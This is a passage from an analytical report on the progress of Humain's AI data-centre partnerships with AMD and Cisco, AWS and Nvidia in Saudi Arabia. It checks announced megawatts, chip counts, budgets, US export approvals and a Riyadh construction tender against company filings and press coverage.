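The near-term targets slipped, although the long-term ones grew. At Amin's pace of 50 MW a quarter, 200 MW would have been in service by the end of September 2026. The 13,000 chips would use at most a fifth of that.

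The change raised the maximum planned capacity from 100 MW to 250 MW and delayed it by about a year. The partners gave no reason for the delay. It need not mean that money had run short, because waiting for a newer chip may allow more work to be done with the same electricity.

Whether the partners reach 1 GW by 2030 will depend on how fast they build after 2027. Even if they finish all 250 MW by the end of that year, they would have to add about 60 MW every quarter for the next three years. Humain appears to have installed less than that with AMD in the first 19 months of the deal. At Amin's $40.5 million per MW, the full gigawatt would cost about $40 billion.

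### What AMD and Cisco told investors

It is unclear whether the joint venture legally exists. In November 2025 AMD's warning to investors listed the venture's "expected timing and formation" among the forecasts that might prove wrong. By August 2026 AMD had dropped the word "formation" and wrote of "AMD's joint venture with Cisco and HUMAIN", as though the venture already existed. Cisco's warning in the same release still covered the venture's "anticipated timing, consummation and expected benefits", where "consummation" means the closing of the deal. But Cisco had used the same words in November, so it may have copied the paragraph. The August release did not give the venture's name, closing date or shareholdings.

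AMD's accounts suggest that any investment it had made by the middle of 2026 was small. Companies normally use the equity method to record stakes that give them influence over a business but not control, as a minority share in a joint venture usually does. In its report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the quarter ending 27 June 2026, AMD (2026) valued all such investments at $302 million, up from $176 million six months earlier. Even if the whole increase had gone into the Humain venture, it would be 1.3% of $10 billion. AMD also said it had no obligation to fund the companies in which it held these stakes. A stake too small to give AMD influence could instead be among its other holdings in private companies, worth $1.7 billion.

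After the quarter ended, AMD made new investment commitments of up to $5 billion, which it expects to pay through its 2028 financial year if certain conditions are met. AMD did not name the recipients, and nothing in the filing connects the money to Humain. The payment period overlaps with the venture's next phase, but AMD invests in many companies.

AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ending in March 2026 shows that AMD still expected $264 million in revenue, across all customers, from signed contracts originally meant to last more than a year. A binding five-year order from Humain for billions of dollars of chips would have made that total far larger, so AMD almost certainly had no such order at the end of March. Humain may still have been buying chips, because the total excludes contracts of a year or less, and customers can buy that way for years. The total evidently also excludes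 AMD's 6 GW agreement with OpenAI.

In its overview of the June quarter, AMD described its agreements with OpenAI and Meta, each for up to 6 GW, but not the Humain deal. The deal's smaller size alone could explain the omission. If all $10 billion became AMD revenue, spread evenly over five years, it would amount to $500 million a quarter, about 7% of AMD's data centre revenue for the June quarter.

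AMD (2026) did list Humain in its earnings announcement for the same period, among the companies deploying Helios, a rack built around MI400-series chips. Much larger customers such as Microsoft and Meta were also on the list. Under the August plan, the venture's MI400 chips arrive from 2027, so Humain was probably preparing for Helios and not yet running it on any scale. Cisco (2025) had named Humain as a new alliance in its annual letter to stockholders but gave no sum.

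### The $10 billion since May 2025

AMD did not repeat the $10 billion figure in its main statements about the project. The November 2025 and August 2026 releases give the project's size only in megawatts or gigawatts, as does AMD's *LEAP 2026 advancing AI across the Middle East* (2026), a post about the Riyadh conference where the partners presented the live system.

The press kept using the $10 billion figure. Reuters mentioned a "$10 billion collaboration" in November 2025. In its report on the live system, Middle East AI News still described a plan to invest "up to $10 billion". The figure appeared in a passage about a small AI system that AMD and Humain were launching for Saudi businesses. The outlet credited AMD, Cisco and Humain as its sources, so the phrase may have come from one of the companies.

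Middle East AI News described the $10 billion as part of a venture targeting 1 GW, which would halve the budget per MW to $10 million. On the OpenAI figures, that wouldn't cover AMD's own hardware. Since May 2025, the partners have doubled the capacity they hope to build, but they have not published a new budget.

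## What became of the AWS AI Zone and the Nvidia chips

The AWS AI Zone and the Nvidia supercomputer have made less visible progress than the AMD project. AWS now plans to offer up to 50 MW in the zone by 2028. In September 2026, Humain's Nvidia-powered cloud had 1.1 MW running, enough for roughly 470 chips. There is no public sign that Humain has switched on the 18,000 GB300s that Nvidia announced in May 2025.

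### How the AI Zone's size changed

In November 2025, at an investment forum in Washington, AWS and Humain first said how large the zone would be. Amazon announced plans to "provide, deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI accelerators" at a data centre in Riyadh. The accelerators would be a mix of Nvidia GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips, but the partners did not give the split or a deadline. Fortune (2025) wrongly described all 150,000 as Nvidia's.

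Amin called the zone "the beginning of a multi-gigawatt journey" for the two companies. Their next announcement came in May, when HUMAIN (2026) said it would sell HUMAIN ONE, a system for building and managing AI agents, through AWS's online marketplace. The company repeated the plan to invest more than $5 billion, in almost the same words as in November, but gave no figures for chips or megawatts.

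On 31 August 2026, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, Amazon announced that AWS and Humain would make "up to 50 megawatts" available in the zone by 2028. This time it mentioned neither the 150,000 accelerators nor the $5 billion.

| Announcement | Size of the zone | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | None given | None | "$5 billion-plus" |
| November 2025 | Up to 150,000 accelerators | None | May 2025 plan restated |
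| May 2026 | None given | None | May 2025 plan restated |
| August 2026 | Up to 50 MW | 2028 | None given for the zone |

The 50 MW is far too little power for 150,000 GB300s. AWS still presented it as part of an "expanded" collaboration, and the trade press repeated this in headlines such as Developing Telecoms' *AWS expands Humain AI Zone plans, Saudi Arabia cloud region on track* (2026).

### How many chips 50 MW can run

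The answer depends on whether the 50 MW includes cooling and other equipment, which AWS did not specify. Humain's plans for the B300, a close relative of the GB300, provide a third estimate. Humain expects about 6,000 B300s to need 14 MW, or 2.33 kilowatts each.

- With cooling and other equipment at peak: 50 MW ÷ 3 kW ≈ 16,700 chips
- At Humain's ratio for the B300: 50 MW ÷ 2.33 kW ≈ 21,400 chips
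- Counting only the racks: 50 MW ÷ 1.875 kW ≈ 26,700 chips

A 50 MW zone full of GB300s would therefore hold between 11% and 18% of the 150,000 accelerators. If all 150,000 were GB300s, AWS and Humain would need between 280 and 450 MW to run them.

Trainium chips draw different amounts of power, and AWS has not said how many it will install or which generation. But they are unlikely to let 150,000 accelerators run on 50 MW. That would leave 333 watts for each accelerator, less than a fifth of what a GB300 needs in its rack, and this would have to cover its share of the servers and perhaps the cooling.

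AWS has not withdrawn the figure of 150,000 accelerators. That figure never had a deadline, whereas the 50 MW does, so the 50 MW may be a first stage. Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية* (2026), based partly on an interview with AWS's regional head, Madhavi Reddy, gave both figures in the same sentence without noting the mismatch. AWS may still intend to install all the chips eventually, or the newspaper may have taken the older number from the November announcement.

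The $5 billion budget doesn't show how much capacity the partners will build either. At Amin's rough cost of $40.5 million per megawatt, 50 MW would cost about $2 billion, while 150,000 GB300s would cost at least $11 billion. The full $5 billion would pay for about 123 MW, but some of it is for AWS services and training, so the partners could spend it all and build less.

### Who is paying for the zone

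Neither company has disclosed Amazon's share of the $5 billion or how much of the total they have spent, and their hints have been inconsistent.

In November 2025 Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, spoke of combining Humain's "local expertise and investment" with AWS's technology. That suggests Humain would provide a good part of the money. Amin said the partnership had a "groundbreaking commercial model" but did not explain it.

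Reddy's interview suggests the opposite. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that AWS's own capital investment in Saudi Arabia would exceed $10.3 billion, which is the sum of the $5.3 billion for the AWS Region and the $5 billion for the zone. If so, Amazon would be paying for both in full. That is hard to reconcile with the "joint investment" announced in May 2025, or with the money set aside for training, which is not usually capital spending. More likely, somebody added the two announced sums together.

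### The AWS Region and the overlap question

Amazon had already promised $5.3 billion for the Region when TechCrunch reported the "$5 billion-plus" figure in *AWS enters into 'strategic partnership' with Saudi Arabia-backed Humain* (Wiggers, 2025). The sums are so close that it was reasonable to ask whether Amazon was announcing the same money twice.

Amazon's press release, *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone*, calls the zone "an additional investment", and Reddy's total also includes the two sums as separate amounts.

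The budgets for the Region and the AI Zone could still overlap on training. When Amazon announced the Region in March 2024, it said the investment would include teaching cloud computing skills to students and developers. The $5 billion for the AI Zone also covers training. Amazon mentioned its plan to train 100,000 Saudis in both the 2025 AI Zone announcements and the August 2026 update on the Region, so those courses could be funded from either budget. They would be a small part of either one, since most of the Region's money is for data centres.

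The $5.3 billion for the AWS Region pays for three groups of general cloud data centres, each with its own power and cooling. Banks, government agencies and other customers will use them for ordinary computing as well as AI. People still confuse this project with the AI Zone. *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (Rijo, 2026), for example, combines the Region's $5.3 billion with the zone's capacity and deadline.

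The Region has kept to its schedule much better than the Humain projects have. In 2024 Amazon promised to open it in 2026, and at the end of August 2026 the company said it was "on track to launch in December". The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) gave the same date. Amazon had apparently not announced the opening by 3 December, with four weeks of the month left.

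Amazon has not published how much it has spent, even on the Region. In August, only months before the opening, it still described the $5.3 billion as "planned" investment.

### The US export licence

Nvidia needed a US government licence to ship the chips to Humain. The United States requires one for exports of its most advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia, largely because officials fear that China could get hold of them. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* notes that the Biden administration had kept tight limits on such exports to the Gulf. Trump's support for the deals in May 2025 did not remove the need for a licence.

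Humain had started building data centres in Riyadh and Dammam and expected both to open in the second quarter of 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*, which cited Bloomberg. Each would start with up to 100 MW of capacity, and Nvidia's first batch would be 18,000 chips. Saudi authorities had approved the imports, but Startup Scene's *Humain to Import 18,000 Nvidia AI Chips for New Data Centres* reported that Humain was still waiting for US approval.

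The approval came on 19 November 2025, six months after the Riyadh forum. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. It gave the same allowance to G42, the Emirati AI company, which is why some headlines put the total at 70,000.

The allowance was almost twice what Humain needed for the supercomputer, but it was a maximum, and the department did not confirm that Humain had ordered anything. Hawkins explained in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that "equivalent" referred to computing power, so a faster chip would use up more of the allowance than a GB300.

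The department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which its export control bureau would monitor. The department did not publish the details, and Hawkins's sources on the approvals declined to give them, so it's unclear how long Humain needed to meet the conditions or whether they delayed any shipments. Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists no end date for the approval.

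### Whether the 18,000 GB300s arrived

Humain received its first Nvidia shipment in December 2025. Young's *Saudi PIF-backed HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* quotes Amin as saying that his team would have everything "up and running before the start of the new year". Amin did not disclose the number or model of the chips, so the shipment could have been anything from a few racks to a large part of the 18,000.

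The next firm evidence came in September 2026, when Humain launched a cloud service on Nvidia hardware at LEAP. Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*, reported that it had 1.1 MW in operation. At 2.33 kilowatts per chip:

- 1,100 kW ÷ 2.33 kW ≈ 470 chips, or 2.6% of 18,000

The hardware also differed from what Nvidia had announced. Humain's cloud runs on HGX B300 servers with eight GPUs each, whereas the promised supercomputer was to use GB300 racks, which connect 72. Both systems use the same generation of GPU, so customers can run similar work on them, but the cloud is not the first part of that supercomputer unless Humain changed the design.

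Humain's 18,000-GPU supercomputer was probably not running by the time of the kingdom's main technology conference. Humain had strong reason to publicise it there, but presented a 1.1 MW cloud instead. The company may own other Nvidia chips that it has not installed, or that it runs outside its cloud.

The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses the cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, and Humain said customers were using more than 90% of the capacity. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* presented this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply, but the evidence is weak because 90% of 1.1 MW is only about 1 MW, and a government ministry is among the first customers of a state-controlled company. Filling 500 MW would require far more demand from private companies.

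### Nvidia's later plans

In November 2025, while the first chips were still on their way, Humain and Nvidia announced a much larger plan to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. The original plan was for "several hundred thousand" over five years, all in Saudi Arabia, and the new one added sites in the United States. At 2.33 kilowatts each, 600,000 chips would need about 1.4 GW, nearly three times the 500 MW in the May announcement.

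Fortune reported at the time that Humain had also agreed to build a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia, with Nvidia chips, for Elon Musk's AI company xAI. It is unclear whether the 600,000 chips include those for xAI or the AWS zone.

A statement that Humain "plans to deploy up to" 600,000 chips is not a commitment, although Middle East AI News described the programme as one of the largest "committed" build-outs in the world. The export approval that week covered the equivalent of 35,000 chips, under 6% of that total. Chips for American sites should not need an export licence because they would stay in the country, but Humain did not disclose how many would go there.

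The plan that Humain announced in October 2026 was more modest and more detailed. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) put the new capacity at 84 MW, including 50 MW for an American customer that it did not name. xAI would fit that description, but so would many other companies. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) set out the parts:

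- 14 MW of HGX B300 systems, with about 6,000 GPUs. Humain planned to start installing Blackwell Ultra hardware, the family they belong to, in the last quarter of 2026.
- 50 MW of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, for the American customer. The target is June 2027.
- 20 MW of Vera Rubin for Humain's own cloud, in July or August 2027.

The two Vera Rubin projects would have about 21,000 GPUs between them, and both still depended on final agreements. Humain gave no contract value or financing terms.

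Humain did not clarify whether the 84 MW was on top of its earlier targets, but the numbers suggest that much of it was not new. In September it had said that its cloud would grow from 1.1 MW to 35.1 MW by 2027. The October plan gives the same result:

- 1.1 MW running + 14 MW of B300s + 20 MW of Vera Rubin = 35.1 MW

If the match is not a coincidence, the 50 MW for the American customer was the only addition to what Humain had announced the month before.

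The export allowance could also be too small. After 6,000 B300s and the chips already in the cloud, Humain would have room for the equivalent of about 28,500 GB300s, assuming a B300 counts the same as a GB300. The 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would fit only if each counted as no more than about 1.4 GB300s, which would be a small improvement for a new generation. Humain's AMD chips may use up some of the allowance too. Humain will probably need another approval to complete the plan, unless it has already received one or the American customer obtains its own.

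If everything in the October plan arrives on time, Humain will have about 85 MW of Nvidia capacity by August 2027. That would be 17% of the 500 MW, with 27 of the 60 months gone. None of the chips in the October plan are GB300s, and Humain has not said whether it ever placed the original order or, if it did, what happened to it.

### The Riyadh construction tender

Humain was still looking for a builder for one of its Riyadh data centres in October 2026. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that the company had invited bids for a 100 MW facility called Al-Saad, which could later be expanded to 200 MW. The contract would cover engineering, procurement and construction and cost an estimated $1 billion.

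A tender comes before the main construction contract, so contractors had probably not begun the main work at Al-Saad. The tender shows that at least 100 MW of Humain's planned capacity in Riyadh was still at an early stage. Humain's first data centre in the city, also with up to 100 MW, was supposed to have opened by the end of June. The tender does not prove that this one is late, because Humain had announced several sites in Riyadh and Al-Saad may be a different one.

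Construction was further along on the Red Sea coast, where Humain and DataVolt had started work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

According to the tender, Humain expects to pay $1 billion for the building work on 100 MW, or about $10 million per megawatt, presumably without the AI chips. That is about a quarter of Amin's figure of $40.5 million per megawatt for a complete data centre, which is plausible if chips and other computer equipment make up most of the rest.

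Electricity could also delay the sites. Nexithon Technologies argues that Saudi Arabia has plenty of chip announcements but too few timely power connections.

Al-Saad has no known link to AWS, AMD or Nvidia. It is in Riyadh, where the AI Zone is also due to be, and would be large enough for the zone's 50 MW, but Humain has several other projects that could use the space.
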